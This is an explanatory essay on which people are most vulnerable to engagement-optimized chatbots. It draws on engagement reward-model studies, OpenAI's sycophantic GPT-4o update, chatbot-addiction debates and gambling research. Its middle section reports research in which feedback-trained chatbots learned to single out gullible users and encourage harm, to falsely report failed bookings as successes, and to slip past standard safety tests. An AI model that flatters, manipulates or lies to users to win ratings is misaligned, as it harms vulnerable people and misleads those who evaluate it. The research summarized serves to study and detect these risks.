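# Which People Are Most Vulnerable to Engagement-Optimized Conversational AI, and Why

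## What do "engagement-optimized" and "vulnerable" mean?

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a computer program that replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and are then trained further on human feedback. People use them to write, code and look things up, and also to vent, flirt, play out stories and ask for advice about their lives. Companies can train and design these products to keep people talking. This probably does little harm to most users, but some report that they cannot stop, some withdraw from friends, and a few have become deluded or died by suicide after long exchanges. Which users are most vulnerable, and why, is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer partly because researchers use "engagement-optimized" and "vulnerable" in several senses.

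Engagement optimization means training or designing a product to raise use, return visits, ratings or spending, whether or not this serves the user. Whether a product fits this definition depends on what its developer measures and rewards, and the developer need not have bad intent.

### How a chatbot comes to be optimized for engagement

The clearest published case comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the team used users' behavior to judge which replies were engaging, instead of paying people to grade thousands of them. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there. The team used millions of such examples to train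 a reward model, a second program that scores a candidate reply by the chance that the user will carry on. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and showed the user only the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product, conversations were up to 70% longer with this system than with the chatbot alone, and user retention was more than 30% higher.

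Meta has since done something similar on a much larger scale. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies to the same message and picked the more engaging one. A reward model turned these choices into scores: if $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ in conversation $x$, then

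$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a wider gap means the higher-scoring reply is more likely to be preferred. Other models predicted what real users would do next, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, and the team used those two predictions to help select replies for training. Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies. Meta tested each new version on a random group of users for seven days, measuring "breadth" (how regularly the average user engaged) and "depth" (how much people engaged, among those who engaged at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

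Version 12 was the exception. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model only estimates what holds people's attention, and training too hard to maximize that estimate stops improving engagement. The live test on minutes or return visits therefore decides which version is kept.

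A developer can also drift into optimizing for engagement through user ratings alone. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which probably helped to weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI launched the update. The company began withdrawing it within days.

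Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that returning shows the product is useful. Often it does, but people who have come to depend on a chatbot also return daily, so counting visits doesn't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

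Features around the model can keep people engaged. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, point to memory: a system that retains personal details between conversations feels more like someone who knows you. Personas give users a particular character to return to, and notifications prompt them to do so. A service can also discourage users from leaving. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, reproduce a message that Character.AI showed people about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Researchers call this sort of behavior relationship-seeking, meaning that the chatbot presents itself as a social being and tries to build a bond.

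### Companions and assistants

Companion AIs, such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, are chatbots offered mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Assistant AIs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots offered mainly for tasks and information. The distinction is based on how companies present their products, which is a poor guide to how people use them.

Before running a trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A third (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose AI for this (68%), and few used products designed for companionship (5%). American figures look similar: Shi and colleagues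 cite a national survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. They also cite company reports that only about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve it. Both can be true, since many people may seek support occasionally but make many other requests. Shi and colleagues argue that people mostly slide into seeking support while using AI for something else. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and gets a warm answer.

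### Which harm?

Studies of chatbots measure different kinds of harm. Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Lower well-being covers loneliness, depression and anxiety. Well-being can stay flat while attachment grows, as it did over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial. Delusion, self-harm and violence are rarer and far more serious. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), an article on chatbots and mental illness, takes its examples of these from media reports, but its evidence on loneliness and dependence comes from studies by OpenAI and MIT. Another harm is lost money, which is the obvious one from gambling machines and from loot boxes, the video-game purchases whose contents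 are decided by chance.

The people at risk may differ by type of harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and sorted them by what their questionnaires measured into three strands, none of which concerned money. Compulsive use was associated with depression, social anxiety, low self-esteem, younger age and being male. Emotional dependence was associated with anxious attachment (a persistent fear of losing the people one is close to) and with seeing the AI as humanlike. Loneliness was associated with both. Over-reliance on AI for thinking, which the literature often also calls "dependence", was associated with academic stress and trust in the technology.

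These are rough patterns, mostly from one-off surveys, and the questionnaires are unreliable. One combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" in a single score, so two people could get the same total for unrelated reasons. Another study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

### Three routes to harm

People may be harmed because they use a product more than others do, because the same amount of use harms them more, or because they lack things that would help them recover, such as close friends, savings, a doctor or sleep. Strictly, vulnerability means a higher chance of harm than other people have from the same product at the same level of use. A heavy user who is otherwise like everybody else is therefore highly exposed rather than vulnerable. A daily time limit could protect that user, but it may do little for someone whom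 half an hour of flattery can push into a crisis.

In practice, the routes overlap. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient who was strained by work and caregiving, withdrawn from others and short of sleep. At first, using a chatbot helped the patient calm down. The use then became harder to regulate and entangled with delusional beliefs. One case cannot establish causation, but the strain, withdrawal and lack of sleep seem to have mattered at least as much as the product.

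### Risk factors, causes and how to read the numbers

Suppose a survey finds that lonely people score higher on emotional dependence. Loneliness is then a *risk factor* because it is associated with a higher rate of harm, and a company could use it to guess which users are in trouble. It is a *cause* only if making people less lonely would make them less dependent. The survey can't establish this, because dependence on a chatbot could also make people lonely by displacing their friends, and depression could cause both. A *moderator* is a characteristic that changes how much a product affects a person. To test whether loneliness is one, researchers would randomly assign both lonely and sociable people to use the chatbot or not, and check whether the effect is larger among the lonely. Strictly speaking, calling a group vulnerable is a claim about moderators, but most of the available studies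 only report risk factors.

Studies in this literature often report a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 how often they used chatbots and whether they felt dependent on them, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the two. Squaring it gives 0.28, so about 28% of the variation in people's rank on one measure is associated with their rank on the other. That is large for a survey of this kind, but the two measures partly overlap, since participants themselves named constant use as one meaning of "dependence".

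An *odds ratio* compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who do not. A *number needed to harm* is how many people must be exposed for one extra person to be affected, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned adults to relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding versions of a chatbot for a month and counted those who came to want it more while liking it less. They report an odds ratio of 1.28 and a number needed to harm of 23. Together these imply that the share rose from roughly 21% to roughly 25%. The odds rose from about 0.27 to 0.34, which gives the odds ratio of 1.28, and the difference of about 4.3 percentage points is one person in 23. Odds ratios exaggerate changes in the risk of common outcomes, and here the risk rose by only about a fifth.

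The same odds ratio can describe very different amounts of harm. If an outcome normally affects one person in 1,000, an odds ratio of 1.28 means about one extra case for every 3,600 people. That would be trivial if the outcome were a passing attachment, but catastrophic if it were suicide and the product had hundreds of millions of users. The number needed to harm is also an average over everyone in a trial, so it doesn't identify which people will be harmed.

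### Is heavy use an addiction?

No diagnostic manual contains a disorder of chatbot use (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*), but the questionnaires are based on addiction medicine. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes how researchers adapted criteria for substance and behavioral disorders to the internet, gaming and smartphones, and then to ChatGPT. The criteria include preoccupation, distress when the activity is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction (tolerance), loss of control, and damage to work or relationships.

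Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that new technologies regularly set off moral panics. They say that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and they find no such evidence in the research on chatbots. They fear needless treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool. The prevalence figures give them some support. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates in which 32.7% showed "addictive patterns", which is hard to believe as a rate of illness.

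Social media data support the same conclusion. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from 190,335 school students in 40 countries. Preoccupation and tolerance formed a separate group from the other items and had almost no relationship with psychological problems, poor sleep or life satisfaction. The other items were related to these outcomes, but weakly. Splitting the scale in two improved its statistical fit only slightly, so the better argument for separating the items is that preoccupation and tolerance had almost no link to harm. Keen and troubled users both think about social media a lot, so preoccupation alone doesn't distinguish them.

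Shen and colleagues counter that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. They analyzed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use and found accounts of relapse and of conflict with the rest of life that match the standard components of addiction. Because they searched for posts about addiction, their sample shows that such experiences exist but not how common they are. The match is also weaker evidence of addiction than it sounds, because *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found all the same components in people who overuse decongestant spray.

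A sensible middle course is to use impaired control, together with real damage, as the test, much as the World Health Organization (WHO) does for gaming disorder, which it recognizes as a diagnosis. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the disorder by impaired control over gaming, growing priority over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair a person's functioning and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. The definition does not include hours played. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT. Many programmers spend longer than that with a chatbot, so hours alone would not have identified his problem. His sleep and work suffered, and he improved after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with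 two sisterly characters.

Even careful studies apply this test unevenly. Suh and colleagues define problematic use by difficulty in regulating it, but they dropped from their ten-item scale the item about failed attempts to cut down, because it overlapped with another survey question. They also added an item about becoming "fully absorbed". A high score on that version is therefore weaker evidence of lost control than the term "problematic use" suggests.

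The word "addiction" can also exclude the people in question. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* cites a strict definition under which a behavior does not count as an addiction if an underlying disorder explains it or if it is a way of coping. A depressed woman who talks to a chatbot all night to cope would not meet that definition, even if the habit harms her. A test for impaired control can miss people too. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret truth has no wish to stop, so a questionnaire about failed attempts to cut down would not identify him as having a problem.

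## Why does maximizing engagement fall hardest on a few users?

A small share of users often accounts for most of a product's use and revenue. A company that trains and tests the product to increase total use or spending is therefore fitting it mainly to those users. This would be fairly harmless if they were just enthusiastic. The best evidence on whether they are comes from gambling, because online casinos and bookmakers record every bet and researchers have long surveyed gamblers about harm.

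### How much comes from the heaviest users?

Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed a year of transactions, up to June 2019, from 139,152 British accounts with seven large operators. When they ranked customers by the amount staked, the top 1% supplied 37.4% of the operators' revenue, the top 5% supplied 66.9%, the top 20% supplied 89.2%, and the bottom half supplied about 0.5%. Most businesses depend less on their best customers. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers brought in 67% of sales on average. The top 1%'s share of gambling revenue also varied by product, at 59.8% in virtual casino games and 34.2% in online bingo.

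Measuring over a short period understates the concentration. In *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling*, Deng, Lesch and Clark (2021) studied 30,902 accounts at British Columbia's provincial online casino. The 20% of players who lost the most accounted for about 81% of losses in the first month but 90% over the year, partly because they kept coming back while lighter players played on and off. A week-long product test, such as the ones Meta ran on its chatbot characters, could similarly understate how much a product depends on its regular users.

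### Heavy spenders and problem gamblers

Account records show how much people spend on gambling but not whether it is causing them problems, so researchers turn to surveys that ask about both. In *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) used large telephone surveys from France, Québec and Germany. They classed anyone who scored at least 3 on a screening questionnaire as a problem gambler. This is a fairly low bar, since the questionnaire used in France and Québec labels scores of 3 to 7 "moderate risk". In France, problem gamblers were 4.8% of gamblers but accounted for 40.2% of spending. The figures were 2.7% and about 31% in Québec, and 4.6% and 32% in Germany.

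The French and Québec surveys also allowed Fiedler and colleagues to separate the games:

| Game | France: share of players | France: share of spending | Québec: share of players | Québec: share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 4.7% | 24.2% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| Sports betting | 19.2% | 58.5% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Poker | 18.6% | 63.3% | 8.0% | 43.6% |
| Other table games | 15.9% | 76.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% |
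| Slot machines | 9.9% | 41.0% | 8.7% | 76.3% |

In Québec, problem gamblers made up about 8% of the players of every game except lotteries, but they supplied 16% of the money in sports betting and 76% in slot machines. A product can therefore depend heavily on troubled users without attracting an unusual number of them, if it gets far more out of each one. The exact figures are imprecise because the Québec survey found only 162 problem gamblers who reported their spending, so some estimates rest on a few dozen people or fewer. Gamblers may also misremember what they spent. Forrest and McHale describe a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site tried to recall their wins or losses over the previous month, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

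Estimates of how much gambling money comes from high-risk gamblers can be unstable. *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports a British survey of online panel members who bet on sports at least monthly. In autumn 2020, the 14.1% who scored 3 or more on a problem-gambling questionnaire accounted for 43.5% of all spending. In the three months before the pandemic, a similar group (13.1%) had accounted for only 28.5%, less than the 31.3% from people who scored 1 or 2, whom the questionnaire classes as low-risk. In online sports betting during that earlier period, high scorers were 14.6% of bettors but accounted for only 11.9% of spending. A few people probably explain much of the swing, since some participants reported spending more than £50,000 on one activity in three months, and the high scorers' share can change greatly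 depending on whether one such person scores 2 or 3.

Heavy spending is strongly linked to problem gambling, but many heavy spenders are not problem gamblers. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviews a Finnish survey in which the top 4.2% of spenders supplied half of all spending. Only 29% of these top spenders were problem gamblers, and 54% of problem gamblers were not top spenders. Problem gamblers were 2.8% of the whole sample, which implies a rate of roughly 1.6% outside the top group, so a top spender was about 18 times as likely as anyone else to be a problem gambler. Deng and colleagues found a weaker link in the same direction. Of the fifth of players who lost most, 16% had at some point barred themselves from gambling, against 6% of the rest.

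Wealth does not seem to explain most of the pattern. In the British accounts, people in the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25% of losses on slots, casino games and bingo, compared with 15% for the least deprived fifth, according to the University of Liverpool, whose researchers worked on the data. When the team surveyed 1,806 of the account holders in 2021, those who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to have gambling problems. Some heavy spenders can presumably afford their losses. Researchers call them "healthy and wealthy", and neither account records nor a short questionnaire can rule them out.

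Loot box spending follows the same pattern. In pooled surveys of 7,767 buyers, the top 5% of spenders, who each paid more than $100 a month, supplied about half the revenue. Spending rose with problem-gambling scores (a correlation of 0.34) but had almost no relationship with earnings (0.02). Still, problem-gambling scores leave most of the variation in spending unexplained, so many big spenders probably have no gambling problem.

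Heavy use is thus a fair but imperfect sign of harm. A product that depends on its heaviest users will depend partly on people in trouble, but some heavy users are merely enthusiastic, and some people in trouble spend little.

### What an average hides

A developer can make things worse for heavy users without knowing they exist. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 980 of them for 20 minutes a day and 20 of them for 300 minutes. The heavy users are only 2% of users, but they account for 6,000 of the 25,600 daily minutes, or 23%.

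The developer now tests a version that raises the heavy users' time by half, to 450 minutes (seven and a half hours) a day, and cuts everyone else's by a tenth, to 18 minutes. Total use rises to 26,640 minutes, so the average goes up by about 4% and the new version passes. But the other 98% of users spend less time on it and, by that measure, like it less.

More generally, if heavy users supply a share $s$ of all minutes, and a change raises their time by a fraction $h$ while cutting everyone else's by a fraction $d$, then

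$$\text{change in the average}=s\,h-(1-s)\,d$$

With $s=0.234$ and $h=0.5$, the average still rises as long as the others lose less than about 15% of their time. Conversely, a change that halved the heavy users' time and raised everyone else's by 5% would lower the average by about 8%, so the developer would reject it.

Heavy users have less influence on other measures. The median user's time would fall from 20 minutes to 18, which would reveal the problem. Counting the days people return also limits heavy users' influence, because someone who already comes every day can't add another. But a company that sells minutes of attention or charges by use has a financial reason to track total use.

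### How training can single out susceptible users

In this example everyone receives the same product, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, and training can teach it to treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

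The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. In the setting most relevant here, a user brings a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger to a therapy chatbot. The chatbot is given notes on the user's age, job, history and character, along with a message, and writes a reply. A copy of Llama plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to write more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down. They repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

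Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. When every user was gameable, the chatbot began encouraging harmful behavior within a few rounds of training. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that no one would notice.

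The team then made most users sensible. The notes on each gameable user implied that the person was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on everyone else implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while answering the rest appropriately.

It may seem odd that such a small group can have this effect, but the arithmetic is simple. If a share $p$ of users is gameable, and the chatbot treats them in manner $a$ and everyone else in manner $b$, then

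$$\text{average rating}=p\,R_g(a)+(1-p)\,R_n(b)$$

where $R_g$ and $R_n$ are the ratings that gameable and other users give. As long as the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, training can adjust $a$ and $b$ separately. The best $a$ is then whatever gameable users rate most highly, whether they are half of all users or 2%. A smaller group mostly means slower learning, because fewer conversations reveal what works on its members. Unlike in the example with minutes, nobody in this group has to be a heavy user, and the majority loses nothing and has no reason to complain.

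If the chatbot can't tell which users are gameable, it may behave harmfully toward other users too. In one variant, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, so only the later conversation could distinguish them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

To test whether the chatbot relied on words like "gullible" to identify gameable users, Williams and colleagues replaced those words with an irrelevant cue, making gameable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made the original model more careful. But half of the users in these variants were gameable, so the results don't establish that a faint cue is enough when the group is as small as 2% of users.

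### Tests and remedies that failed

Standard safety tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer to suit the user's opinion and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. A third test measured how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original. This is probably because nothing in the test questions suggests that a susceptible person is asking, so a test has to include such people to catch the behavior.

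The team tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behavior fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but scores on the standard tests improved. A developer who relied on those tests would have believed the remedy was working.

In the second, another model read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of it worked consistently. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and training on ratings had taught it to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking,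 which is harder to spot and doesn't help them either.

### How much can simulated users tell us?

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The simulated users who rewarded bad advice were language models instructed to do that, so the results don't show how many people would do the same. The simulated users also gave more feedback than real people, because they rated every reply, while real people rate replies only when they feel like it. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough. That seems right, and it makes targeting a risk that developers should check for, but no one can estimate the size of that risk from this evidence.

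Other results make it more credible. Harmful behavior also emerged when the team trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model. However, they report this for their settings in general, not for the 2% case. They also cite an experiment with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. Those models had no information about the individuals judging them, so they could not have learned to target anyone in particular.

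The closest case in a real product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But its flattery was general, so expert testers could sense it and any ChatGPT user could encounter it. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users most inclined to believe it, the A/B test results could have been just as good, the testers would probably have noticed nothing, and far fewer people would have complained. The episode is decent evidence that users' ratings can push a model toward sycophancy, but not that the model targeted particular users.

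Training for longer-term rewards might teach a system to make people more susceptible, as well as to find those who already are. Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot over only one or two exchanges, because training became unstable when they tried up to ten. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a simulated system that recommends political content and is rewarded for engagement over a longer period. The system consistently learned to polarize its users with early recommendations, because polarized users responded more reliably to later ones. A chatbot rewarded for return visits over several weeks could in principle learn to make users more dependent, because dependent users would return more often. The users in this study were also simulated, and much simpler than people.

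## Who is harmed by gambling machines?

On a gambling machine, a player bets, sees the result within seconds and can bet again immediately. A player can make several hundred bets an hour, so small stakes add up. If someone stakes $1 a spin for 600 spins an hour and the machine keeps 10% of stakes on average, the expected loss is $60 an hour. A weekly lottery usually keeps a larger share of each stake, but someone who loses has to wait days for the next draw.

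Other features make losses easier to overlook. In a near miss, two jackpot symbols line up and the third stops just above or below the line. This is an ordinary loss, but it can feel like a sign that a win is close. Experimental results are mixed on how much near misses prolong play. Machines also present some losses as wins. Someone who bets 20 cents across 20 lines and gets back 8 cents has lost 12, but the machine still plays the music and flashes the lights of a win. Players who count such spins as wins overestimate how often they have won.

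Regular players often describe becoming so absorbed that they forget time, money and their worries. Some call this state "the zone", and some say they play more to stay in it than to win. If so, the machines should appeal most to people who have something to escape.

### What goes with gambling problems

The broadest figures come from 104 population surveys, mostly from the United States, Canada and Australia. Researchers pooled them to compare people who scored at least 3 on a problem-gambling questionnaire with everyone else. The spending surveys used the same low threshold.

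| Characteristic | Odds ratio for problem gambling |
|---|---|
| Gambles online | 7.6 |
| Plays gambling machines outside casinos | 7.2 |
| Plays poker | 5.4 |
| Has attempted suicide | 4.9 |
| Has problems with alcohol or drugs | 4.7 |
| Has anxiety problems | 3.8 |
| Has a relative who has had a gambling problem | 3.7 |
| Has depression | 3.3 |
| Belongs to an ethnic minority | 2.2 |
| Is male | 2.1 |
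| Is under 30 | 2.0 |
| Has an income in the bottom third | 1.4 |
| Plays a weekly lottery | 1.4 |

The types of gambling people do are at the top of the table, mental health and family are in the middle, and demographic traits are near the bottom. Employment status made no difference. But each figure covers only one characteristic at a time, and people answered most of the surveys only once. For example, young people may have more gambling problems because they are more impulsive, and some of the suicide attempts may have followed gambling debts.

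*A Multivariate Evaluation of 25 Proximal and Distal Risk-Factors for Gambling-Related Harm* (Browne, Hing and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,174 people in Alberta who gambled at least monthly. It measured harm with ten yes-or-no items, such as increased credit card debt, and entered 17 background characteristics into one statistical model to separate those that overlap. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor in the model by a wide margin, followed by having grown up with an adult who had a gambling problem. Taken separately, their correlations with harm were 0.32 and 0.28. Religiosity and a lack of social support made small contributions. Youth, low income and little education were each associated with harm when considered alone, but these associations almost vanished once the model included the other characteristics.

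Age and income can still matter. If young people come to harm because they are more impulsive, a statistical model that holds impulsivity constant will show no effect of youth, even though young people are at greater risk.

Personality studies also link problem gambling to higher neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, irritable and low, and to lower conscientiousness, which covers self-discipline and organization. The size of these links is uncertain. *The Association between the Five-factor Model of Personality and Problem Gambling* (Dudfield, Malouff and Meynadier, 2022) combined 20 samples with 32,222 participants in total and reported average correlations with problem gambling of *r* = 0.31 for neuroticism and *r* = −0.28 for conscientiousness. *The Relationship Between Gambling Problems and the Five-Factor Model of Personality* (Strømme, Børstad and colleagues, 2021) reported similar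 averages, 0.27 and −0.30, from a partly different set of studies.

However, the three largest samples in Dudfield and colleagues' analysis, which contain 80% of its participants, gave correlations with neuroticism of only 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in problem gambling, and one of 0.08 for less than 1%. The average is higher because the method gives small samples nearly as much weight as large ones, and many of the small studies compared diagnosed gamblers with healthy volunteers, which leaves out the people in between and exaggerates the correlation. The average also includes an implausibly high 0.81 for women in a twin registry. Diagnosed gamblers probably differ from other people in personality, but a personality test given to the general public would be a poor way to find them.

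### What came first?

Studies that follow people over time can show whether a characteristic was there before the gambling problem. Browne and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such studies in young people, which identified 13 individual risk factors, most with small effects. The strongest were being male, doing poorly at school, being impulsive and childhood temperament. Because these factors came before the problem, debts and distress from gambling can't explain them.

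Early gambling is harder to interpret. Among older adults in Singapore, those who started younger were more likely to be problem gamblers, even after researchers adjusted for income and spending. But an early start may reflect impulsivity or a family gambling problem rather than cause later problems. In Alberta, gambling with parents as a child, or going along when they gambled, made no clear difference once the model included family gambling problems. The family's problem seems to matter more than the exposure, though a survey can't separate what children learn from what they inherit.

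Depression and anxiety may partly result from gambling. *Adult Gambling Problems and Histories of Mental Health and Substance Use* followed 1,365 Australians from adolescence and found no link between earlier symptoms of depression or anxiety and risky gambling in adulthood, although some earlier substance use did predict it. Fewer than 1% had become problem gamblers in the full sense, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases. There is also some evidence that gambling problems can come first. In a study of 10,231 older Americans, those with at least one symptom of problem gambling had 2.5 times the odds of later developing generalized anxiety disorder.

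Other cohorts did find that mental health problems came before gambling problems. *Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* (Price, Hilbrecht and Billi, 2021) reviews cohorts from Canada, Sweden, Australia, New Zealand and Massachusetts, and lists mental health among the influences on later gambling problems. The most consistent predictors were past gambling problems and heavy gambling. Between half and two-thirds of the people in the high-risk category at any one time had relapsed. *Risk Factors for Gambling Disorder* (Moreira, Azeredo and Dias, 2023) describes one of the Canadian cohorts, which followed 4,121 adults for five years. A current problem was the best predictor of a future one. A big win was also a strong predictor, and it can happen to anyone who plays and would not show up on a personality test.

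### Money, company and distance

Low income is weakly associated with gambling problems in most surveys. In a survey of 1,410 older people, many of them poor, an income below $20,000 raised the odds of a gambling problem by a factor of 1.4, while visiting a casino at least monthly raised them by a factor of 2.6. *Gambling behaviors in Israeli adults* found that people with gambling problems were more deprived and distressed than other regular gamblers, and had more heavy gamblers in their family or social circle. Gambling can cause deprivation, but it is less likely to be the reason a person's relatives gamble.

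Evidence on whether living near gambling venues increases harm is mixed. Price and colleagues list living near machine venues as one influence on future gambling problems, but in an Alberta sample of people who already gambled every month, distance had almost no correlation with harm (−0.06). A nearby venue may do more to start people gambling than to increase harm among regular gamblers, and distance matters little for people who gamble on their phones.

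The people at risk also vary by product. Hing, Russell and Browne (2017), in *Risk Factors for Gambling Problems on Online Electronic Gaming Machines, Race Betting*, asked Australians which kind of gambling had caused their problems, and compared 98 people who named online machines with 64 who played them without trouble. The two groups didn't differ significantly in age or sex, whereas problem gamblers on sports and races were younger and more often male. About 21% of the problem gamblers on machines were in serious psychological distress, compared with none of the other machine players. The problem gamblers also had lower incomes, played more often, and were more likely to drink or take drugs while gambling. This fits the idea that people use machines to escape, but a single survey can't show whether the distress or the gambling problem came first.

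### Starting late in life

Older people are less likely, on average, to have a gambling problem. In the pooled surveys, the odds of problem gambling were about a quarter as high for men over 55 as for men under 35, and about a third as high for women over 55 as for younger women. But when older people do have a gambling problem, machines are often the cause. *Gambling disorder in late life* (Prezzavento, Quattropani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people aged 55 and over. Slot machines were the main problem among 168 older callers to an American helpline and among older patients in treatment. In another American study, 66% of older problem gamblers preferred slots, while 74% of younger ones preferred games of strategy.

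Many of these people had previously gambled for decades without trouble or had hardly gambled at all. In that last study, the older problem gamblers had developed the problem at an average age of 50, and the younger group at 22. Of 37 older patients in treatment, more than a quarter had developed their gambling problem within the previous five years. A stable trait such as impulsivity can't by itself explain why a problem begins at 60. Retirement, bereavement and failing health are more plausible triggers, because they take away company and routine and leave more empty time.

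Of these risk factors, loneliness has the strongest evidence. In a survey of about 400 older Australians who played machines, roughly a third gave isolation as a reason, and a similar share played to escape stress or depression. Those without a partner were about twice as likely to play for five or more hours a week (21% compared with 9%). A smaller Australian study found that men without partners were lonelier, and that lonelier men and women had worse gambling problems. Women without partners were no lonelier than other women, so living alone is only a rough guide to who is isolated.

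### Three routes into trouble

The pathways model, which the researchers Alex Blaszczynski and Lia Nower proposed in 2002, tries to explain how people as different as someone who has been reckless since school and someone who started playing after a spouse's death can both develop gambling problems. In this model, everyone who develops a problem has access to gambling and is conditioned by unpredictable wins to keep playing, but people differ in the traits and experiences they had before they started.

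*Conditioned* gamblers had no disorder before they started gambling. They play often, pick up mistaken beliefs about their chances and chase their losses, and any depression or heavy drinking comes later. *Emotionally vulnerable* gamblers were already anxious, depressed or poor at coping, and they gamble to escape. *Impulsive* gamblers, whom the model also calls antisocial, act rashly in many areas of life, tend to start young and often misuse alcohol or drugs.

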